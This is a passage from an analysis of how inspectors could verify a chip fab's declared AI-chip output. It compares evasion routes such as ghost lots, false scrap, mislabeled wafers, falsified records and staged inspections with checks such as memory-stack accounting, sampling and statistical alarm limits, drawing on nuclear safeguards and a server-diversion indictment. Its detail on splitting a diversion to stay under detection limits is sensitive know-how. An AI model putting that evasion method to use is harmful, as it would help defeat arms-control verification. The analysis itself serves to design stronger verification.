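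The INF inspectors never needed to search people, but inspectors at a fab might. If 3,000 workers left each day and each scan took ten seconds, scanning them all would take a little over eight hours of machine time, so a few airport-style lanes could be enough. Getting a state to let foreign inspectors search its engineers would be harder. The INF Treaty barred aircraft from landing inside the fence except in emergencies. A similar rule at a fab would have to cover small drones, because a day's hidden dies weigh only 400 grams.

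For declared shipments, inspecting at the gate would detect more than sampling on the factory floor. The example fab ships about 13 boxes of wafers a day, six or seven of which are declared as holding products other than AI dies. Inspectors could open each of those in a clean cabinet, count the wafers and photograph one. Over a year they would check all 2,400 non-AI lots instead of a sample of 67, and would catch any lot made up entirely of mislabeled wafers, as long as they could recognize the pattern on the wafer. Eight random openings a year, as under the INF Treaty, would have only about a 30 percent chance of finding such a lot.

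Most of the cost is staff. Thirty inspectors at each of 20 advanced fabs would total 600, not counting any at packaging plants. Chip companies have tried something similar on a small scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run at the fab, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. It calls this expensive, open to abuse and unwieldy for products that combine dies from several sources.

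### The bridge between two SMIC buildings

Monitoring the exits is only useful if the perimeter encloses the whole factory, and it can be hard to say where a factory ends. In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that a bridge with an automated overhead track connects two fabs belonging to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, so wafers can move between them without leaving the cleanroom. One fab was making advanced chips and was on the US Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it. The other officially ran only older processes and could import many machines that the first could not.

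Patel and colleagues then ask whether anyone believes that the two buildings share nothing over the bridge, implying that restricted wafers cross it to use the other building's machines. They cite no shipping record, machine log or witness. The inference is plausible because an automated track is built to move wafers, but those wafers might all be older products, and large chipmakers often link buildings for ordinary reasons.

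They also describe pairs of fabs with no reported bridge between them. Pengjin, a company free to import most equipment, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. For export controls, they advise treating all fabs in China as interchangeable.

If only one of the buildings linked by the SMIC bridge were declared, the operator could send 26 ghost carriers across unchecked on the morning of a count and bring them back in the afternoon. The agreement should count linked buildings as one site and let inspectors enter both, so that a verifier wouldn't have to establish what crosses the bridge. If the state refused, inspectors would need their own wafer counter on the track and the power to halt traffic on it during a count.

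International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors missed a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq while inspecting only declared buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had pursued the program in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting. States then gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

### Rooms and machines missing from the floor plan

Inside the fence, inspectors would compare the building with drawings the operator had filed. They could measure each floor with a laser scanner and look for space that is not on the drawings. On later visits, a new scan would show any wall that had moved.

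A hidden machine would be easier to find than a hidden storeroom because it needs pumps and pipes. The subfab, the floor under the cleanroom, holds pumps, gas lines and power supplies. An etching machine needs vacuum pumps and an exhaust, so pumps connected to no declared machine would need an explanation. A storeroom big enough for 26 carriers needs only clean air and a door, so inspectors would have to open cupboards as well as look for undeclared halls.

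An undeclared room or machine would make every route easier:

| Route | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Ghost lots | A place to put carriers during a count, and machine time that no declared log records |
| Inflated scrap and split lots | Machines that can go on processing a wafer after its record has closed |
| Falsified yield | A private tester to find the working dies, and a saw to remove them |
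| Mislabeled products | A store for a second set of masks, and for genuine networking wafers to show inspectors |

An undeclared etching machine, however, would take over only the steps it performed, and a ghost lot would still have to go through declared machines for most of the 1,400 steps. The operator would gain most from an undeclared machine of the type that limits the fab's output, often a lithography machine. But an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine would be hard to hide, because it is about the size of a bus and ASML knows how many it has sold.

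Inspectors may know who bought a machine without knowing where it is. Patel and colleagues point out that a company can take delivery at a warehouse and later move the machine into any fab, restricted or not. Inspectors would need to find each machine's serial number at its declared address, and keep checking that the machine was still there.

### A bare die still needs a package and memory

Even if the operator gets all 100,000 dies out of the factory, a packaging plant still has to join each one to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and someone has to test the assembled packages.

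If the plant skipped the wafer test, at a yield of 60 percent it would have to package about 167,000 dies to get 100,000 working chips, and it would lose the good memory packaged with each defective die. An operator short of memory would therefore want a tester, and would have to hide the testing too.

The amount of memory needed depends on the chip's design. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors at about eight stacks each. At that rate, 100,000 910Cs would need about 800,000 stacks. Each 910C contains two large dies, so the example fab's 100,000 single-die chips would need about 400,000 stacks, at four per die.

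Inspectors would be no more likely to find the memory in a search than the dies. A stack is about 11 millimeters square and less than a millimeter thick, so 400,000 would fill about 35 liters. But the makers know how many stacks they sold, and most HBM still comes from three companies outside China. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean company SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

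Packaging is concentrated as well. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI chips, and that no alternative matches its scale or yield. That reasonably describes the world market, but an operator hiding 100,000 chips doesn't need TSMC's scale. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024. Many used loose dies made by TSMC, which were presumably packaged in China for Huawei. The need for packaging would therefore be unlikely to stop a Chinese operator on its own.

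### An account of memory stacks

If the operator depends on foreign memory, the verifier could ask the three suppliers to report every stack they sell, then follow each one to a finished chip at a declared address:

*stacks delivered = stacks in declared chips + stacks in ruined packages + stacks in stock*

The example fab's declared output of nearly 2.3 million dies would use about 9.1 million memory stacks a year, and the hidden chips would add 4.4 percent to that. The memory account would show the extra use whether the operator had hidden the dies as ghost wafers, false scrap, false failures or networking chips. No single check inside the fab covers all of those routes. The memory account would also cover chips from a secret fab.

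The operator could still claim that the packaging plant had ruined the missing stacks. Inspectors could check this claim by asking to see the ruined packages, which would be kept in a sealed store, as scrapped wafers are.

Memory can also be smuggled. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that memory has reached China inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong, and that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which suppliers sent China nonworking chips with memory attached. A supplier's books would list those memory stacks as built into a product, so the account has to follow each stack to a chip that inspectors can find and test.

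A state could evade the account entirely by using memory and dies stockpiled before the agreement. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates. At 400,000 a year, that would supply the example fab's hidden chips for 17 years, longer than anyone would want to make the same chip. Dies can be stockpiled too. Huawei stored TSMC dies, including those from the Sophgo order, and used them in later production. The verifier would have to count memory and unpackaged dies when the agreement began, but negotiations long enough to attract publicity would give a state time to hide both.

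### Domestic memory in China

At the end of 2026, China could not yet make HBM in large quantities. CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary working memory, planned to begin limited production of an advanced type called HBM3E by the end of the year, sources told Reuters in October. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, which now looks too high.

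Huawei's own memory is harder to assess. In 2025 the company announced two types for its Ascend 950 processors, one with 144 gigabytes of capacity (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is now shipping its own HBM without naming the source, although no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) repeats claims that Huawei builds and runs memory fabs with SwaySure, a state-controlled company, as part of a network of at least 11 fabs. Huawei denies the claims, which rest on media reports and analysts' posts.

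The memory may come from an undisclosed Chinese fab, old foreign stock or somewhere else. This uncertainty is a problem for a verifier, because accounting for memory stacks works only if it includes every supplier.

The definition of HBM could also become outdated. Huawei is due to present a custom design in February 2027 that bonds five whole wafers together and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. An agreement that counted only standard stacks might miss this design. 王 says it is unclear whether it is related to the memory planned for the Ascend chips. An operator could also use slower, ordinary memory, though Patel, Kourabi and colleagues consider that unsuitable for training leading models or running them at scale.

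### When one state controls every step

While memory is scarce, a verifier who knows how much a state has can work out the most chips it could finish, even if the state lies about everything else. With only 2 million memory stacks, a state could finish 500,000 single-die chips at four stacks each, counting both declared and hidden chips. If it declared 400,000, the verifier would know that at most another 100,000 could exist. But the verifier has to get the stack count from someone other than the state.

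A state with its own memory makers, packaging plants and testers could falsify that number too, so inspectors would have to look for ghost lots at the memory fab. If a stack needs eight memory dies, a wafer holds 550 and a quarter of those dies end up in working stacks, the operator would need about 23,000 memory wafers a year for its 400,000 stacks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put CXMT's capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers a month, so this would be less than 1 percent of a year's production, compared with 2.2 percent of wafer starts at the example fab.

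HBM makers use machines that ordinary memory does not need to drill vertical connections through each memory die and to stack the dies, so inspectors could concentrate on those machines. But this work can also happen outside the memory fab. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for both steps. Inspectors would need access to the packaging companies as well as the memory makers, and would need to count what leaves each plant themselves.

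## Combined paths, false alarms and the checks compared

The operator has five main ways to keep AI dies out of the declaration, and the verifier has thirteen checks. The table compares them for a state-directed operator that wants 100,000 hidden chips a year from the example fab. "Detects" means inspectors who did the check properly would probably catch the diversion within a year. "Detects only if" means the result also depends on the condition in the last column.

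| Check | Ghost lots | False scrap | Dropped child lots | False test failures | Mislabeled wafers | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer purchases | Detects only if | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | All suppliers report honestly, and inspectors also count test wafers |
| Other supplies and power | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | |
| Physical inventory | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Misses | Misses | The hidden wafers are still on the floor during the count |
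| Records audit | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Misses | Misses | Machine logs show the extra processing, and the operator can't edit them |
| Machine instruments | Detects | Detects only if | Detects only if | Misses | Misses | The fab keeps processing the wafer after its record stops |
| Layout inspection | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | The operator uses an undeclared room or machine |
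| Scrap custody | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses | |
| Retesting | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses | |
| Product sampling | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects only if | Inspectors recognize the design as an AI chip |
| Identifier matching | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Inspectors find hidden chips in use |
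| Packaging and memory accounts | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | The state has no secret stock of memory and no memory maker of its own |
| Portal monitoring | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Misses | Detects only if | The wafers leave whole and, if mislabeled, inspectors recognize the design |
| Interviews and tips | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Detects only if | Someone who knows is willing to talk |

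Only three of the 65 cells are an unconditional "detects", and dropped child lots and mislabeled wafers have none.

Product sampling misses ghost lots because inspectors choose lots from the declared list, which omits them. Even if inspectors came across a ghost wafer by chance, its AI pattern would match that of the AI lot whose number the operator had copied.

The machine instruments detect ghost lots if inspectors match every run to a declared lot. They detect false scrap only when the operator reports the loss early, because a wafer reported as failing its final test needs no more processing for them to record. Scrap custody misses dropped child lots because these lots have no scrap entry for inspectors to follow up. Portal monitoring misses false test failures because a working die can leave on a declared wafer in a declared box, or in someone's pocket if the fab cuts its own wafers.

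Supplies and power miss everything because a diversion of about 2 percent is within normal variation.

### Splitting the chips among four paths

Suppose the operator hides 25,000 chips by each of four paths: ghost lots, false scrap, false test failures and mislabeled wafers. Each of the three wafer paths would need about 660 wafers a year, or 26 to 27 lots. The false failures would lower the declared yield by 0.66 percentage points, instead of 2.65 if they hid all 100,000 chips. The operator might hope each amount is too small to detect.

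Against random sampling, this doesn't help. A sample of 67 lots gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 106 mislabeled lots. With a quarter as many mislabeled lots, the chance that all 67 are honest is

*(1 − 26.5 ÷ 2,400)⁶⁷ ≈ 0.475*

and the chance of detection falls to about 52 percent. But the operator now has to get past four checks. If all four are independent and equally sensitive, the chance of escaping every one is

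*0.475⁴ ≈ 0.05*

The combined chance of detection is back at about 95 percent, because each hidden lot adds about the same risk of discovery whichever path it takes.

The inspectors have to take four full samples to achieve this. If they divided the 67 examinations among four groups of equal size, they would have only a little over a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion, whether or not the operator split it.

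Real checks also differ in sensitivity. About 660 of the 1,860 AI wafers recorded as scrapped would be false scrap, so if scrapped wafers had to be kept in a sealed store, inspectors could ask to see six and have more than a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. A well-informed operator would avoid false scrap and use the path with the weakest check.

An operator can also combine paths, for example by recording blanks for ghost lots as test wafers, or by sending falsely scrapped wafers out in a box labeled as networking chips. In nuclear accounting, the IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" (MUF is material unaccounted for) for entries such as measured discards and transfers to waste. If nobody verifies these entries, an operator can adjust them until the books balance. A fab operator could use entries for scrap, test wafers and engineering wafers in the same way. But each link between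 paths also gives inspectors another chance to detect the scheme. If they open the networking box at the gate, for example, they will find wafers with the wrong pattern.

### Hiding in the margin of error

Splitting works much better against a check that estimates a quantity and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a limit, as the independent yield test does. The IAEA used to apply a similar rule to plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Under this rule, the smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect was 3.29 times the measurement uncertainty.

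The figure is twice the 1.645 standard errors used to set the yield test's alarm limit. That margin keeps false alarms to 5 percent, and a loss twice as large as the margin exceeds the limit 95 percent of the time.

A quarter of that loss is only 0.82 standard errors, so it triggers the alarm only when a random error adds at least as much again. This happens about 21 percent of the time. For four independent estimates, the chance of at least one alarm is

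*1 − 0.795⁴ ≈ 0.60*

If the fab is honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is

*1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19*

| | Random sampling | Estimates with an alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, all 100,000 chips on one path | 95% | 95% |
| Detection on each path, 25,000 chips each | 52% | 21% |
| Detection by at least one of four checks | 95% | 60% |
| False alarms, one check | Close to zero | 5% |
| False alarms, four checks | Close to zero | 19% |

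The inspectors could raise all four limits until the combined false alarm rate was 5 percent again, but their chance of detecting the split diversion would drop to about 28 percent. They would do better to convert each estimate into a number of hidden chips, add the four numbers and test the total.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) shows that when a state spreads a diversion over several accounting periods, testing the total gives the highest chance of detection that inspectors can guarantee, however the state divides the material. The same mathematics applies when a state splits a diversion across several paths. When inspectors add four independent estimates, the errors partly cancel, so the total has twice the error of one estimate. A diversion of 3.29 times the standard error of one estimate is therefore 1.645 times the standard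 error of the total, which is exactly the alarm limit.

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of detection is therefore 50 percent. The operator can't lower that chance by dividing the chips differently. To bring it back to 95 percent, the inspectors would have to halve the error of every estimate. For yield, that means testing about 15,000 dies instead of 3,750.

An operator could also spread the diversion over the four quarters of a year. A test of the annual total is again the best defense, but as Avenhaus and colleagues point out, inspectors can't complete it until the period is over. By then, the chips made in the first quarter could have been running for months.

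### When an honest fab triggers the alarm

False alarms add up across many fabs. Suppose inspectors make four estimates a year at each of 20 declared fabs, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Even if every operator is honest, they should expect four false alarms a year. If one operator is cheating and has split its diversion, the inspectors have a 60 percent chance of an alarm at that fab, but they should also expect alarms at three or four of the 19 honest ones. About six in seven fabs with an alarm would be honest.

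An alarm should therefore lead to a larger sample and then to a check on individual wafers or dies. Finding AI wafers throughout a box declared as networking wafers is much stronger evidence than a yield that looks two percentage points too low. In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues wrote that nuclear inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm. They also advised against running every available statistical test at once, because inspectors could then no longer control the false alarm rate.

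Lyman thinks nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of detection, just as travelers accept them at airport security. This seems reasonable for a fab if an alarm only means taking more samples, but it would be much harder to accept if each alarm stopped production.

Technical experts can calculate these rates, but governments have to decide which are acceptable. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

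Daley also argues that more assurance usually exposes more secrets. At a fab, governments might accept a larger margin of error to keep test programs and chip layouts private.

### Checks that fail together

The combined figures of 95 and 60 percent assume that the checks fail independently, which is wrong when several checks use the same record. The scrap rate, the share of repeated exposures, the declared yield and the number of test wafers can all come from the MES. An operator that gives the verifier a false copy of the MES data can set all four to ordinary values. The statistical tests would then be nearly useless, however many the inspectors ran. Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the operator's data is genuine and note that inspectors have to verify it in some other way.

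A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the chance that one trick defeats every check, and *m* the chance that the diversion escapes them all when they fail independently:

*chance of missing the diversion = c + (1 − c) × m*

If *m* is 5 percent, as in the sampling example, and *c* is assumed to be 20 percent, inspectors would miss the diversion 24 percent of the time. Adding more checks with the same weakness could not bring this below 20 percent.

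The MES is not the only shared weakness:

| What goes wrong | Checks that could fail together |
|---|---|
| The operator supplies a false copy of the MES | Records audit, comparisons of scrap and yield, sampling from the operator's list |
| The operator learns of a visit in advance | Physical inventory, layout inspection, product sampling on the floor |
| Inspectors accept an AI design as a networking chip | Product sampling, imaging of declared boxes at the gate |
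| The state controls the suppliers | Wafer purchases, memory accounts |
| Sensor data crosses the operator's network | Machine instruments, cameras |

A physical count, a sealed sensor or an honest supplier's sales records would still be useful if the MES records were false, because the operator would have to make the false records agree with all of them. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data*, an analysis of falsified nuclear accounts, finds that this need for consistency gives inspectors more chances to detect falsification. At a fab, the closing count for March is also the opening count for April. An operator that overstated its unfinished wafers in March would have to come up with the missing wafers in April, invent a loss or overstate the count again.

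A second inspectorate may not provide an independent check. Lyman describes a leak at Thorp, a British plant that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel. The leak spilled liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and the operator's accounting staff noticed an anomaly only after eight months. Euratom, the European inspectorate, had the operator's accounts and access to process data for its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that it had noticed any earlier. One possible reason is that both relied on much the same measurements.

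At Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in Japan, the IAEA agreed to share a laboratory with the operator instead of having its own. Lyman attributes compromises like this to cost and convenience, and warns that sharing creates an opportunity for tampering. A chip inspectorate would be tempted to share equipment too, since a fab already has the testers and microscopes that inspectors need.

### How many people have to keep quiet

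Some paths require many more people to keep the secret than others. Falsifying yield probably requires the fewest: a few test engineers to change the program or its results, and a few workers to remove the dies. Faking scrap also requires the people who record losses, investigate them and look after the scrapped wafers. Ghost lots involve planners, shift leaders, programmers who maintain the false MES, and workers who hide carriers before a count.

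With mislabeling, many engineers would know that they were making an AI chip, but only those who had seen the declaration would know that the operator had lied about it. An agreement could make mislabeling riskier for the operator by requiring it to show its staff the list of declared products.

If each of *k* people has a chance *p* of reporting the scheme in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

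*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

The numbers of people in this table are assumptions, and so are both values of *p*:

| Path | People who know | At least one report, *p* = 1% | At least one report, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False test failures | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| False scrap | 30 | 26% | 3% |
| Mislabeled wafers | 50 | 39% | 5% |
| Ghost lots | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| All four together | 190 | 85% | 17% |

Splitting the diversion can weaken the statistical tests, but the operator then has to trust 190 people instead of ten. The last column shows how much a state could lower the chance of a report by threatening them. If threats reduce each person's chance of reporting from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance that someone reports the combined scheme drops from 85 to 17 percent.

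To counter such threats, Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and giving them ways to report that withstand intense state surveillance. They also want inspectors to interview staff in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. They believe both measures could be ready within a year. But asylum is much less useful to an engineer whose parents or children can't leave the country, and a state can coach employees before an interview or punish them afterward on an unrelated charge.

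Choosing interviewees at random would give them some protection, because being interviewed would not mark anyone as an informer. If the example fab has 3,000 workers, 50 random interviews have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 190 people who know about the combined scheme. The chance of including at least one of the ten people who know about false test failures is only 15 percent. An interviewee who knows about either scheme may still say nothing.

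Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn what employees are too frightened to tell an inspector. Baker concludes that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear sites mainly or entirely from such agencies. An agency might intercept a message about ghost lots or recruit one of the planners. The accused state could dismiss the tip as disinformation, so inspectors would still need to find the wafers.

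### A staged inspection

A site visit can mislead inspectors. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme to send servers containing Nvidia AI chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say the defendants had many of the servers shipped on to China and filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to see.

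According to the indictment, the defendants reused some of the same replicas when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also reports, from the indictment, that the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled access to the sites and helped produce false leases for data center space.

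Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that another defendant, Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said the people involved deceived the company.

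Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat the case as proof that people can fake an on-site inspection. They add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. They recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people they meet, check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

The fab equivalent of a dummy server is a used test wafer with a copied serial number, which would fool only inspectors who didn't look at the wafer's pattern. A state running its own fab could prepare a more convincing display than a few brokers could with dummy servers, and it would control the surveillance cameras. However, inspectors based permanently at the fab could have their own cameras running while the operator prepared the display.

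### The nuclear record

Baker's 2023 review gives some grounds for optimism about declared plants. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the inspections that cover all of a state's declared nuclear material. There were reports of much smaller diversions, for example in Yugoslavia and South Korea.

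This record provides little evidence of how often the inspectors would catch a serious attempt, since no serious attempt is known. The inspections may have deterred states, or states may have preferred secret sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under these safeguards, and the inspections failed to reveal them. After invading Kuwait, Iraq also planned to divert uranium from a safeguarded reactor. It gave up the plan because bombing had destroyed other equipment it needed, not because of the safeguards.

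North Korea's nuclear program is the closest match to a fab that under-reports its output. The first IAEA inspections there found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but diplomacy failed and North Korea later built nuclear weapons. Baker also points out that uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect, but sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so inspectors can't swab a machine for traces of a ghost lot that has already left the fab.

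Lyman's account of plants that process plutonium is much less reassuring:

| Plant | Unexplained plutonium | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel plant at Tokai, Japan | About 69 kilograms by 1994 | The operator cleaned out and replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million, and reported less than 10 kilograms in late 1996 |
| Reprocessing plant at Tokai | 206 kilograms, announced in 2003 | Japan later attributed 147 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 |
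| Cadarache, France | An "unacceptable amount" in 2002 | Euratom took at least two years to accept the operator's explanation |
| Sellafield, United Kingdom | 29.6 kilograms, published in 2005 | The operator said the figure did not mean that any material had left its plants |

Each of the three known amounts is several times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Lyman presents these cases as accounting failures and doesn't claim that anyone diverted the material. At the Tokai fuel plant, much of the material was powder that had stuck to the equipment, but the inspectors could not use their measurements alone to rule out a diversion.

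Most of this measurement problem doesn't apply to wafers, which don't stick to pipes. Ten inspectors could count all the carriers in the example fab in about two hours, while Lyman estimates that a full inventory of a large plutonium plant takes about a week. The nearest equivalents in a fab are uncertain yields, broken wafers and test wafers that nobody tracks properly. If inspectors rely on estimates of these, unexplained differences could last for years.

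Getting a fab operator to resolve a discrepancy would be just as hard as it has been with nuclear plant operators. At the Tokai fuel plant, the IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its sealed equipment and recover the powder, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. A fab operator would have an even stronger commercial reason to refuse a request to stop a production line.

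According to Lyman, the designers of the Rokkasho safeguards said that the most important factor in the safeguards' success was open and full cooperation among the IAEA, the state and the operator. A state hiding chips would have good reason to delay, so the parties could agree in advance on how many days an operator has to explain a discrepancy, and on what inspectors may open, stop or test if the operator fails to do so.
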